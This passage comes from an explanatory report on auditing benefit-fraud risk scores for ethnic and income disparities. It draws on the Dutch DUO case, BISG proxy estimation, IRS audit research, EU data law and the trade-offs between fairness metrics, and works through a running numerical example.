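In April 2026 the government accepted that it also owed damages. Under the scheme in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), students who only had a visit are offered €500, and those whom DUO penalised get €2,000 plus interest or can have their losses assessed individually. The ministry expects to spend about €80 million, roughly half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030. Students who were living with their parents will also be paid, because the state assumes it obtained all the evidence unlawfully.

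### Where group totals fall short

Linkage is the most reliable of these methods, but it can still mislead. In 2019 the same profile rated students with a non-European background high risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin. But the profile couldn't score students whose parents' address was unknown, many of whom were refugees and other recent immigrants. These students were placed in an "unknown" category, which lowered the average for the non-European group. Children born in the Netherlands to non-European immigrants were still overrepresented among the high scores, much as in 2014, and officials still picked students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

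Rounding matters when groups are small. In 2019 officials picked 40 students from the "unknown" category, 75% of whom had a non-European background. A published count of 30 out of 40 could mean an actual count of 26 or 34, so the real share could be 65% or 85%. An agency auditing a single estate or village this way would often get no usable answer.

Researchers also have to use the statistics office's categories. CBS counts the grandchildren of immigrants as Dutch, so nobody could test whether DUO treated them differently. Country of birth is also not the same as ethnicity, as the Court of Justice stressed in *Slagelse*. The method only works in countries that keep such records on everyone and have a statistics office willing to do the work.

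Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, examined what an auditor could have found at DUO without the CBS totals. Their program puts all students in one cluster, splits it in two by their characteristics, and keeps splitting whichever cluster has the most uneven outcomes. They held back a fifth of the data to check whether the differences between clusters were due to chance. For 2014 the program found three clusters, in which the profile had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of students high risk. The CBS totals then showed that about 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these clusters, respectively, had a non-European background.

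The match is good, but without CBS the auditor would have known only that the worst-treated cluster contained many vocational students living near their parents, which was already clear from DUO's rules. In the worked example, the program would report only that the area score disadvantages people in poor neighbourhoods. The program would be more useful for a model like Rotterdam's, with 315 inputs, because nobody can tell from reading such a model whom it singles out. Holstege and colleagues also had to leave out the 34,050 students with an unknown risk, about 38% of whom had a non-European background. They examined only the profile, not the officials' choices.

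### Estimating ethnicity from a name and an address

American regulators and researchers usually estimate race. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The US Census Bureau publishes how the people with each common surname describe their race, and how many people of each race live in each small area. BISG combines the two:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / the sum of the same product over all groups

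In the worked example, 60% of group A live in poor neighbourhoods, compared with 22.5% of group B. Suppose 30% of people with a claimant's surname are in group A and the claimant lives in a poor neighbourhood. Multiplying the surname share by the neighbourhood share gives 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 for group A and 0.70 × 0.225 = 0.1575 for group B. The estimated chance that the claimant is in group A is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.1575), or 53%. For someone with the same surname who lives elsewhere, it is 18%.

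A common variant, BIFSG, also multiplies in a first-name probability. Both versions assume that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. That is false wherever relatives with the same surname live near each other.

American lenders generally may not record a borrower's race except for mortgages, so federal regulators used this method to estimate it in a series of cases over car loans. The first ended in 2013, when regulators ordered Ally Bank to pay borrowers $80 million. Republican staff of a House of Representatives committee later called the approach "junk science".

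### Who gets audited by the IRS

The best-known use of estimated race in fraud and error checks concerns the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which doesn't ask taxpayers for their race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn and colleagues (2023) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits. They used BIFSG to estimate each taxpayer's chance of being Black, then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways.

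1. The weighted estimate counts a taxpayer with a 70% chance of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, and compares the audit rates of the two totals.
2. The linear estimate draws the best-fitting straight line through audit rates and estimated chances. The gap is the difference between the line's value at 100% and its value at 0%.

The weighted estimate treats taxpayers with the same estimated chance of being Black alike, so it is too low if the IRS audits the Black taxpayers among them more often. The linear estimate is too high if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated chance of being Black are audited more often. That might happen because they live in places that attract audits, in which case the linear estimate includes the effect of place as if it were an effect of race. If both conditions hold, the real gap lies between the two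 estimates. The team checked both on taxpayers in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register.

"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap came mainly from differences in audit rates among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. In simulations for this group, Black taxpayers were audited more when returns were chosen to avoid audits that found nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, but not when the returns with the most underreported tax were chosen. The way the IRS selected returns could therefore have produced the disparity, without the IRS using race or setting out to audit Black taxpayers.

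In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it audited Black taxpayers more often than their share of the population would suggest. In September he announced that the IRS would substantially cut audits by letter that focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar credits, and would test changes to how it picked cases. Werfel left in January 2025, and the agency lost about a quarter of its staff in the following months. Fewer audits by letter probably mean that fewer Black taxpayers are audited, but it is unclear whether the ratio of their audit rate to that of other taxpayers has changed.

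### When the address is in both the score and the estimate

BISG uses the address to estimate ethnicity, and the score under audit may also use the address to choose people. If it does, part of the measured link between ethnicity and selection comes from using the address in both.

In the worked example, suppose half the claimants have surnames for which 30% of bearers belong to group A, and the other half have surnames for which 10% do. An auditor who labels each claimant with the likelier group will put 16,875 people in group A, all of them people with a 30% surname in a poor neighbourhood. Only 9,000 of them belong there, and the label misses the other 11,000 members of group A. Because everyone labelled A lives in the areas that the score selects for checks, the score appears to pick group A 6.3 times as often as group B, when the true ratio is 2.67.

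The table also covers a second situation, in which checks still go only to poor neighbourhoods but caseworkers there pick members of group A twice as often as other residents. The table gives the gap between the two groups' selection rates in percentage points.

| How the gap is measured | Checks at random within poor neighbourhoods | Group A picked twice as often as its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
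| Real gap | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| Label each person with the likelier group | 14.0 | 15.9 |
| Weighted estimate | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Linear estimate | 37 | 40 |

In both situations the real gap lies between the weighted and linear estimates, as the tax study's reasoning implies. But that range is too wide to be much use, because the surnames in the example reveal little. A more serious problem is that the real gap nearly doubles from one situation to the other, while none of the estimates moves by more than three points. The estimates mostly reflect the effect of the address and hardly reflect what the caseworkers do. An audit of DUO by this method might have made it look far better than it was.

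Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the error from using proxy race with real names and addresses. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose race is on the register, and assigned each the average car insurance premium for their zip code, age group and sex. All the premiums were for the same standard driver, so apart from age and sex, only zip code could produce a difference between races. The assigned premium is therefore similar to an area score.

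BIFSG labelled almost a third of the Black voters as white, and more than a fifth of those it labelled Black were white. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Xin and colleagues then split the effect of the errors into two steps:

- Mixing people up shrinks the gap. When white people with low premiums end up in the "Black" group, its average falls towards the white one. This alone would have cut the gap to $1.71, or 36% less.
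- The errors aren't random, however. The method is more likely to label someone Black in a mostly Black zip code, and premiums there are higher than race alone would predict. With this included, the estimated gap rose to $3.42, 29% more than the real one.

Adjusting for age, sex and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment didn't remove the second error, and the estimate was still 31% too high. Without these adjustments, the estimated gaps were 14% too low for Asian voters and 6% too low for Hispanic voters. An auditor therefore can't correct the result by subtracting a standard percentage. Huang and Hooker's corrected formula for the Illinois quotes deals with a different error, and they point out that an audit can have both errors at once.

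One way to avoid this circularity is to compare people with different surnames who live in the same place. Xin and colleagues describe such a method, BIRDiE, which corrects the estimates by assuming that surname makes no difference to the outcome once race, address and the other recorded facts are taken into account. That assumption is reasonable for a formula that does not use names, but poor for a caseworker who sees them and may react to them.

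Estimates like these are good enough to flag a possible disparity, particularly when even the lower bound is 2.9. They are a weak basis for concluding that a score with an area feature is fair, or for deciding how much of a measured gap the feature caused.

### Asking claimants

An agency can also ask people their ethnicity, and it needs surprisingly few answers. It needs only group A's share in two samples, one of people selected for a check and one of claimants in general. In the worked example, 40% of the people checked are in group A, or two for every three in group B, compared with one for every four among all claimants. Dividing 2/3 by 1/4 gives 2.67, the ratio of the selection rates. With 400 answers in each sample, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.9 to 3.7. That is precise enough to show a problem, but not to tell whether a small change to the score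 has reduced it.

Refusals to answer do little harm as long as each group refuses at the same rate in both samples. If members of group A are half as likely to reply as everyone else, whether or not the agency selected them, the ratio still comes out at 2.67. But if only the members of group A under investigation hold back, because they fear that the answer will count against them, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the disparity looks smaller than it is. It is better to ask before anyone hears about a check, and better still to let an outside body ask and keep the answers. Xin and colleagues recommend such intermediaries to insurers, who would get the test results without seeing any customer's race. The survey in *Huskey v. State Farm* shows that claimants' lawyers can also collect the answers.

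### What European law allows

The GDPR bans the processing of some kinds of sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Age and sex aren't on the list, so an agency can test its score for disparities by age and sex with the files it already has. It can process data on ethnicity with explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and a claimant may not feel free to refuse the office that pays their rent. There are also exceptions for processing under a national law that serves a substantial public interest, and for statistics and research with a legal basis. The exception for statistics and research makes work like that of CBS possible.

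Estimating ethnicity probably doesn't avoid the ban on processing sensitive data. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them. A European agency that ran its claimants' surnames through a method like BISG would be creating such data.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, in its 2024 form, added an exception that let the supplier of a high-risk system process sensitive data where this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The supplier had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It also had to limit access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it had corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. The requirement to rule out other data is hard to meet for an agency whose statistics office can supply group totals, and the ban on passing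 the data to others makes it awkward to bring in an independent auditor.

The original exception covered only suppliers, so it left out a council that had bought its score from a firm like Xantura. The amendments of 2026, which also postponed the high-risk duties, extended it to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk list. The Commission had also wanted to relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The Parliament and the national governments opposed that, so an agency should plan on the stricter test and check the consolidated text before it collects any data. The exception also has to fit with the GDPR, and as of 2025 Holstege and colleagues still considered it legally uncertain how it does.

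British law is more permissive. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity to monitor equal treatment, provided that they don't use the data to make decisions about the people concerned. Data protection law is therefore rarely a good reason for a British council not to measure the ethnicity of the people its score selects.

The AI Act's exception covers only AI systems. DUO's profile, with its three criteria and a table of points, probably wouldn't have counted as one. An agency with a similarly simple profile will have to go through its statistics office or rely on national law.

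## Choosing a fairness metric for checks

An auditor who knows or has estimated claimants' ethnicity still has to choose which numbers to compare. The four main fairness metrics often give conflicting results for the same score. In the worked example, when all 5,000 checks go to poor neighbourhoods, groups A and B are equal on one metric and far apart on the other three. The agency and its critics could therefore reach opposite conclusions from correct figures.

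### Four rates and four complaints

People who object to a score, or defend it, usually have one of four rates in mind.

| What someone might say | Metric | Group A | Group B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You investigate us more than other people" | Selection rate | 2,000 of 20,000 (10%) | 3,000 of 80,000 (3.75%) | 2.67 |
| "I did nothing wrong, and you keep investigating people like me" | False positive rate | 1,800 of 18,400 (9.8%) | 2,700 of 75,100 (3.6%) | 2.72 |
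| "You check us on weaker grounds than them" | Hit rate | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 300 of 3,000 (10%) | 1.00 |
| "We have to pay our overpayments back, and they get away with theirs" | Recall | 200 of 1,600 (12.5%) | 300 of 4,900 (6.1%) | 2.04 |

Researchers call equal selection rates "statistical parity" or "demographic parity", and equal hit rates "predictive parity". "Error rate balance" means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The false negative rate is the share of real cases that the checks miss, or 100% minus recall.

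The rates also need different data. For the selection rate, the agency only has to know whom it checked, and for the hit rate it also needs the results. The false positive rate and recall depend on how many of the unchecked people were overpaid, which the agency can learn only from random checks. A wrong estimate distorts recall much more than the false positive rate. If the agency believes that 6% of group A are overpaid when the truth is 8%, it will calculate a false positive rate of 9.6% instead of 9.8%, but a recall of 16.7% instead of 12.5%. An agency without random checks therefore shouldn't publish a recall figure.

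### Why no score can be equal on everything

Take a group of N people in which a share p has an overpayment. The checks catch recall × Np of these cases. If the hit rate is h, then for every case the checks find, (1 − h)/h checks find nothing. Multiplying the two gives the number of correctly paid people who get a check, and dividing by the N(1 − p) people who were correctly paid gives the false positive rate:

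FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − h)/h × recall

The figures in the worked example fit:

Group A: 0.08/0.92 × 0.9/0.1 × 0.125 = 0.098

Group B: 0.06125/0.93875 × 0.9/0.1 × 0.0612 = 0.036

If the base rate p differs between two groups, the checks cannot have the same hit rate, the same recall and the same false positive rate in both, unless they never pick anybody who was correctly paid.

The identity became well known through a dispute about COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica reported in 2016 that 44.9% of Black defendants who were not rearrested had been rated higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who were not rearrested. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score was right about equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims were correct.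 The rearrest rates in the data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with equal hit rates had to have unequal error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that doesn't depend on a cut-off. They start from calibration, which means that a score of 0.10 corresponds to a 10% chance in every group. In a calibrated score, the scores in a group add up to its number of real cases. If x is the average score of the people who were correctly paid and y the average score of the people who were overpaid, then

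(1 − p)x + py = p

Each group has one such line. If the base rates differ, the lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where the score is never wrong. Any other calibrated score must give the two groups different averages for correctly paid people, for overpaid people, or for both. The area score is calibrated, and it gives correctly paid people an average of 0.079 in group A and 0.061 in group B. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) found that the conflict remains when calibration is replaced with a weaker condition, roughly that the gap between the groups' average scores should match the gap between their base rates.

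Agencies can use the impossibility result to excuse a gap in false positive rates that base rates only partly explain. In the example, the difference in base rates would make group A's false positive rate 1.33 times group B's if the groups had the same hit rate and recall. It is actually 2.72 times as high. The remaining factor of 2.04 comes from the difference in recall, which arises because the agency sends every check to the places where most of group A lives. An agency that cites the impossibility result should have to report how much of its own gap the base rates explain.

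It also helps to compare the area score with two other ways of choosing 5,000 people. Each cell gives the rate for group A, then group B.

| | Random checks | Poor neighbourhoods | Irregular earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 5% and 5% | 10% and 3.75% | 8% and 4.25% |
| False positive rate | 5% and 5% | 9.8% and 3.6% | 7.0% and 3.6% |
| Hit rate | 8% and 6.1% | 10% and 10% | 20% and 20% |
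| Recall | 5% and 5% | 12.5% and 6.1% | 20% and 13.9% |

Random checks can't be biased, yet they fail on the hit rate and pass on every other metric, so failing one metric doesn't prove unfairness. The score based on irregular earnings does as well as the area score on equality of hit rates, comes closer to equality on the other three metrics, and finds twice as many cases. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports the same pattern in four standard research datasets. Better predictions reduced total unfairness, while techniques designed to make a score fairer mostly moved the unfairness from one metric to another.

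### False positive rates when a check does harm

A home visit, or a review that leaves the rent unpaid, harms people even if it finds nothing. Correctly paid people did nothing to cause this harm, so it seems natural to ask whether they suffer it equally often in each group.

Hellman defends a version of this idea in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. In her view, a hit rate is relevant to what officials should believe about someone with a high score, while fairness is usually about what officials do to people. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In group A, the agency checks 1,800 correctly paid people and misses 1,400 overpayments, a ratio of 1.3. In group B the ratio is 0.6. Hellman thinks such a difference is a reason to suspect unfairness but isn't unfair in itself. That caution is justified, because random checks would also give unequal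 ratios (0.6 for group A and 0.8 for group B).

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) give three main arguments that false positive rates are a poor guide even for deciding whether to suspect unfairness.

- **The rate can change when nobody's treatment does.** Suppose 5,000 more members of group A start claiming a very simple benefit, and none of them is overpaid or checked. Group A's false positive rate falls from 9.8% to 7.7%, although the agency still checks the same 1,800 correctly paid people.
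- **Worse predictions can improve it.** Using the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately blurred the differences between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal when the score for Black defendants was barely better than a coin toss. The people it then picked for detention weren't the riskiest, just the unluckiest.
- **Equalising the rates means using different cut-offs.** If 25% risk were the right cut-off for everyone in the COMPAS data, equal false positive rates would require 17% for one racial group and 31% for the other.

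The worked example shows the last of these. Suppose the agency keeps all its checks in poor neighbourhoods and equalises the false positive rates. It would make 984 checks on group A and 4,016 on group B, and still find 500 overpayments. But a resident in group B would have a 22% chance of a check, compared with 8% for a neighbour in group A with an identical file. Under European law, this would be direct discrimination against group B.

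The philosopher Robert Long goes further in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). He imagines a teacher who marks two classes with equal care. In both classes, 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct and the rest should have been As. In the first class, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and the teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B, and the teacher wrongly gives a B to 4 of the 10. The false positive rates are therefore 10% and 40%. Yet a student in the second class has no reason to wish to be in the first, because the teacher would have marked their paper the same way there. Long argues that if nobody has a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can complain that the procedure is unfair to their own.

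Whether people would prefer to be in the other group depends partly on the assumptions made about them. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) sets out conditions under which equal error rates amount to "envy freeness", meaning that nobody would rather have the other group's treatment. But Long's argument does apply to the worked example as far as ethnicity goes, because a member of group A in a poor neighbourhood has the same one in six chance of a check as a neighbour in group B.

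It doesn't fully clear the score, because the same claimant has good reason to want a different address. Long himself says that an accurate meaning for each score is not enough, since people can also complain that the procedure exposes them to more mistakes than necessary. An agency that holds earnings records but looks only at addresses exposes claimants to such unnecessary mistakes.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone. The cut-off is the cost of the check divided by the benefit of finding an overpayment. If a letter costs the agency and the claimant €80 in total, and finding an overpayment is worth €1,000, the agency should write to anyone with a risk above 8%. If a home visit costs them €150, the cut-off is 15%. On these invented figures, the area score could justify letters to poor neighbourhoods but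 no home visits, because it never puts anyone's risk above 10%. Irregular earners, whose risk is 20%, would qualify for either check.

The method can take account of the burden on a community. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a different cut-off may be right for a group that suffers more from the same decision. Long adds that mistakes may do more damage when they affect a large share of a community, and that outsiders may draw harmful conclusions from the pattern. Both effects seem likely in a district where inspectors visit one in six households every year.

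The objections therefore apply much more to forcing false positive rates to be equal than to using them to choose between two scores for the same claimants. Base rates are the same under both scores, so a lower false positive rate for group A can't come from new claimants joining the group. The agency can also compare the number of cases each score finds, to guard against choosing one that predicts less accurately. By both measures, irregular earnings are a better input than the neighbourhood.

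For a light check, recall may matter more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a screening test that leads to a second look, where equal false negative rates may be the right aim, from a decision to detain someone, where false positives are the bigger concern. A letter requesting one payslip resembles the screening test, while a visit with suspended payments is closer to detention. If the score decides who gets help with a form, a group benefits from a high selection rate. Long gives the example of a cash payment to people at high risk of rearrest, where equalising false positive rates would mean paying fewer Black defendants.

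### Equal hit rates can hide a double standard

If checks on one group find fraud less often, it is reasonable to suspect that officials check that group on weaker grounds. But hit rates can differ between groups even when officials apply the same standard to both, and can be equal when they don't.

Suppose caseworkers check 2,000 members of group A, of whom 500 have a 30% chance of an overpayment and 1,500 have a 10% chance. In group B, they check 3,000 people with a 15% chance and nobody with a 10% chance. The hit rate is 15% in both groups, but caseworkers check claimants with a 10% chance only in group A.

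Now suppose the caseworkers check everyone with a chance of 10% or more, and the 3,000 people this brings in from group B all have a chance of exactly 10%. The hit rates are 15% for group A and 10% for group B. The agency appears to need less evidence to check group B, although the rule is the same for everyone.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A hit rate is an average over everyone above the cut-off, including people far above it, while a double standard shows up only among people close to it. Comparing people who only just qualified for a check solves this problem. In the first case, their hit rates would be 10% in group A and 15% in group B, which reveals the double standard. Few people are close to the cut-off, though, so the agency may need several years of results.

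A score based on area features can be calibrated and still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants without using their race, so it scores people only by zip code and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white applicants in the same zip code default equally often, the score is calibrated, but the bank can still refuse nearly all its Black applicants. The score in the worked example is built the same way, though without the bad intent. Its equal hit rates follow from the assumption that both groups have the same overpayment rate in each type of neighbourhood, so the agency can't use them as evidence that the score is fair.

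To catch this, an auditor needs information that the score left out. Suppose again that irregular earnings cause the overpayments and are equally common in both groups within each type of neighbourhood. People with regular earnings all have a 4% chance of an overpayment, but under the area score 8.3% of those in group A get a check, compared with 2.7% of those in group B. The hit rates did not show this difference between people with the same low risk.

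### Comparing like with like

An agency accused of checking group A too often may answer that the comparison is unfair because the groups differ in relevant ways. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) proposes a measure that takes such differences into account, called conditional demographic disparity, as a minimum standard of statistical evidence for discrimination cases in Europe.

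The unconditional test compares a group's share of the people who got the bad outcome with its share of the people who didn't. Group A makes up 40% of the claimants the agency checked and 18.9% of those it didn't check. The conditional test repeats the comparison among people who share a characteristic, such as their type of earnings. The result depends heavily on which characteristic the auditor picks.

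| People compared | Group A's share of those checked | Group A's share of those not checked |
|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 40% | 18.9% |
| Claimants with regular earnings | 40% | 16.9% |
| Claimants with irregular earnings | 40% | 30.9% |
| Residents of poor neighbourhoods | 40% | 40% |

Within poor neighbourhoods, groups A and B are checked at the same rate, and nobody elsewhere is checked. Controlling for neighbourhood therefore removes the gap in check rates that the auditor is supposed to measure, because the score produces that gap through neighbourhood. The agency could then truthfully say that it treats the two groups alike after controlling for neighbourhood. In court, it should have to justify the disparity with evidence for using neighbourhood, and should not be allowed to remove the disparity by controlling for it.

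An auditor can condition on a fact if the agency has already shown that it is a good reason for a check. Irregular earnings might qualify. The number of earlier checks or past overpayments on file would not qualify if earlier investigators went mostly to poor neighbourhoods, because those records reflect that targeting. The Illinois insurance study likewise conditioned on losses by comparing zip codes with similar losses.

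Comparing people within a neighbourhood still helps show what caseworkers do. In the variation where they pick members of group A twice as often as other residents, 23.8% of group A's residents in poor neighbourhoods get a check, compared with 11.9% of group B's. The overall figures combine this difference with the effect of the score. An auditor should calculate both the overall and the within-neighbourhood figures, and report the latter as a test of the caseworkers.

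### Measuring by income as well

Most agencies already hold each household's income, so they can compare income bands without collecting sensitive data. They should do so even in countries where poverty isn't a protected characteristic, because the main ethical complaint about area features is that they send investigators to the poor. The bands should use the household's own income, since the neighbourhood average would just reproduce the score.

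Suppose that 40,000 claimants in the worked example have low incomes and that 18,000 of them live in poor neighbourhoods. The table divides each group by income.

| | Claimants | In poor neighbourhoods | Checks | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, low income | 11,000 | 8,000 | 1,333 | 12.1% |
| Group A, higher income | 9,000 | 4,000 | 667 | 7.4% |
| Group B, low income | 29,000 | 10,000 | 1,667 | 5.7% |
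| Group B, higher income | 51,000 | 8,000 | 1,333 | 2.6% |

The agency checks 7.5% of low-income claimants and 3.3% of the others. When income and ethnicity are combined, low-income members of group A are checked most, at 4.6 times the rate of higher-income members of group B. Higher-income members of group A are also checked more often than low-income members of group B, so the agency can't explain the ethnic gap by saying that group A is poorer.

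Two income bands are probably too few. In the French data, households with no income had fewer long, large overpayments than low-paid workers, and a single "poor" band would mix the two. The impossibility result applies to income too, so if overpayments are more common in one band, no score can treat the bands equally on every metric, and the agency again has to decide which complaint matters most.

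### How large a gap is too large?

The most quoted tolerance is the four-fifths rule, an 80% threshold for the ratio of two groups' rates, which PwC applied at the Dutch student finance agency. Raghavan and Kim (2024) point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that it isn't a legal rule for establishing discrimination. They also consider it a crude test that flags some practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do.

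The rule is also easy to abuse. It comes from hiring, where selection is the good outcome. Group B's selection rate for checks is 37.5% of group A's, so the area score fails badly. But an agency could count the people it leaves alone, who make up 90% of group A and 96.25% of group B. The ratio is then 94%, and the score passes. By that method, an agency could check one in five members of group A and nobody in group B and still meet the rule.

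Ratios can make small differences look large when checks are rare. If an agency checks 0.4% of one group and 0.1% of another, the ratio is 4, but the difference is three people in a thousand. That may be acceptable if the check is a short letter. An agency should publish both the ratio and the difference, and set limits for each according to how burdensome the check is for the person checked.

Any limit also has to allow for chance. Suppose the agency checked 40 members of a small minority and found four overpayments. The hit rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 23%, so the true rate could be well below other claimants' rate or more than double it. For a group this small, the selection rate is more useful because it uses data on all the group's members, not only the 40 who were checked.

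An agency with a great deal of data may fail an ordinary significance test over a trivial gap. Huang and Hooker avoid this by using equivalence testing, the method they applied to the Illinois insurers, which puts the burden of proof on the organisation. Drug regulators use it to decide whether two medicines work in the same way. The agency passes only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the tolerance band. For a four-fifths limit, the band runs from 0.80 to 1.25.

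The hit rates in the worked example are identical, at 200 cases in 2,000 checks and 300 in 3,000. The test uses the 90% confidence interval for their ratio, which runs from 0.87 to 1.15, so the agency passes. With the same hit rates but a quarter as many checks, the interval would run from 0.75 to 1.33, and the agency would have to report an inconclusive result. Halving the distance between the true gap and the limit quadruples the amount of data needed.

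### Trying the metrics on bank account data

Developers can see how these metrics behave on the Bank Account Fraud datasets before they try them on real claimants. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) published the datasets for this purpose in *Turning the Tables*. The data are based on applications to open an account online with a large consumer bank. To protect the applicants, the team added noise to the records, trained a program to generate similar ones and released only the generated records. The six datasets contain a million applications each, of which about 1.1% are fraudulent. The 30 inputs include age, income, employment status and how often applications come from the same zip code.

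Jesus and colleagues set the cut-off so that it flags 5% of legitimate applicants, and measure recall there. They judge fairness by the ratio of false positive rates, because a false positive denies a legitimate applicant an account. The identity implies that even if a model catches half of all fraud at this cut-off, nine in ten of the people it flags are legitimate.

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 versions of a popular type of model without fairness constraints, and compared applicants over 50 with younger ones. The models that caught the most fraud had a false positive rate ratio of about 0.3, so legitimate older applicants were more than three times as likely to be flagged. The fraud rate for older applicants was about double that for younger ones. The researchers suggest that fraudsters pretend to be older because banks give older customers more credit. If so, the higher fraud rate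 reflects crimes committed in older people's names and is not evidence of how honest older people are.

The other five datasets change the group sizes, the fraud rates or how easy the fraud is to detect. When the two age groups had equal fraud rates, many models treated them more equally. When one group's fraud rate was almost five times the other's, the models were no less fair than on the base dataset, which surprised the team. The best models on the base dataset were often not the best on the versions where the patterns changed over time. An agency that picks its score from one year's figures should therefore measure again the next year.

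Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, used the base dataset to study what happens when both fraud and the older group are rare. Of their 900,000 training records, only 1,332 were fraudulent applications by older people. Three standard models flagged older applicants 16, 46 and 53 times as often as younger ones, far outside the tolerance band of 0.8 to 1.2. But the two models with the highest ratios caught almost no fraud, so their ratios come from only a few flagged applications. A fourth model flagged nobody, so its ratio could not be calculated.

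When Yalcin and colleagues rebalanced the data so that half the records were fraudulent, the ratios fell to between 1.1 and 1.3. This is less impressive than it looks, because the models' accuracy and precision figures are consistent only if about half of the test records were fraudulent too, whereas in real life the figure is one in ninety. One method designed to make models fairer does seem to have been tested on realistic data, and its ratio was 1.18. But it treated the age groups almost equally because it could hardly tell fraudulent applications from honest ones. Its results imply that it flagged more than a quarter of all applicants and that about one in fifty of those flagged was fraudulent.

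Where an auditor divides the groups can also matter a lot. Both teams describe a boundary at age 50, but the older group is 23% of applicants for Jesus and colleagues and 4% for Yalcin and colleagues, probably because the data give ages only in round decades and the teams put applicants in their fifties in different groups. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) uses the same data to compare "rich" and "poor" applicants, split at 0.5 on the income scale.

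A benefit agency can use the datasets to practise calculating the metrics and to see how unstable the metrics are for small groups. The datasets contain neither ethnicity nor average area income, so the agency can't use them to determine whether neighbourhood income is a fair input.

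## Changing the score and watching it in use

An agency that finds a gap it can't justify has to change the score. The table shows what the main changes would do in the worked example, where the agency makes 5,000 checks and starts from the score that uses only the neighbourhood.

| Change | Cases found | Checks on group A | A's selection rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 2,000 | 2.67 |
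| Drop the neighbourhood and retrain on what is left | 391 | 1,375 | 1.52 |
| Replace it with irregular earnings | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1.88 |
| Predict the sum overpaid, not the chance of an overpayment | 250 | 571 | 0.52 |
| Reweight the old files by group | 500 | 2,000 | 2.67 |
| Set a separate cut-off for each group | 500 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Use irregular earnings, but make 1,000 checks at random | 865 | 1,480 | 1.68 |

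Several rows depend on extra assumptions about the claimants, so the table is not a ranking.

### Dropping the area feature or replacing it

Deleting the neighbourhood from the formula is quick, but the remaining weights no longer fit. Suppose the only other input is whether the claimant rents from the council. In poor neighbourhoods 60% of claimants are council tenants, compared with 20% elsewhere. Among people in the same kind of neighbourhood, tenancy makes no difference to overpayments, so the developer's method will have given it a weight of zero. If the agency deletes the neighbourhood without refitting the weights, everyone gets the same score.

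If the developer retrains the score without the neighbourhood, tenancy gains weight, because 7.8% of council tenants have an overpayment, compared with 5.9% of other claimants. Tenancy now stands in for the neighbourhood. The agency checks only council tenants, finds 391 cases instead of 500, and still picks group A one and a half times as often as group B. After retraining, the developer should see which weights have grown and run the proxy tests on those inputs.

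Facts from the claimant's own file usually make a better substitute, as irregular earnings do in the example. Collecting them costs money, but the agency loses few cases if its records are incomplete. If it knew about only a third of the irregular earners, it would still have about 5,200 people with a 20% chance of an overpayment, enough for all 5,000 checks. However, it would check nearly all of them every year and never check the other 10,400 irregular earners. Which earners it knows about might depend on something as arbitrary as whether their employer files returns electronically.

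### Weakening the feature

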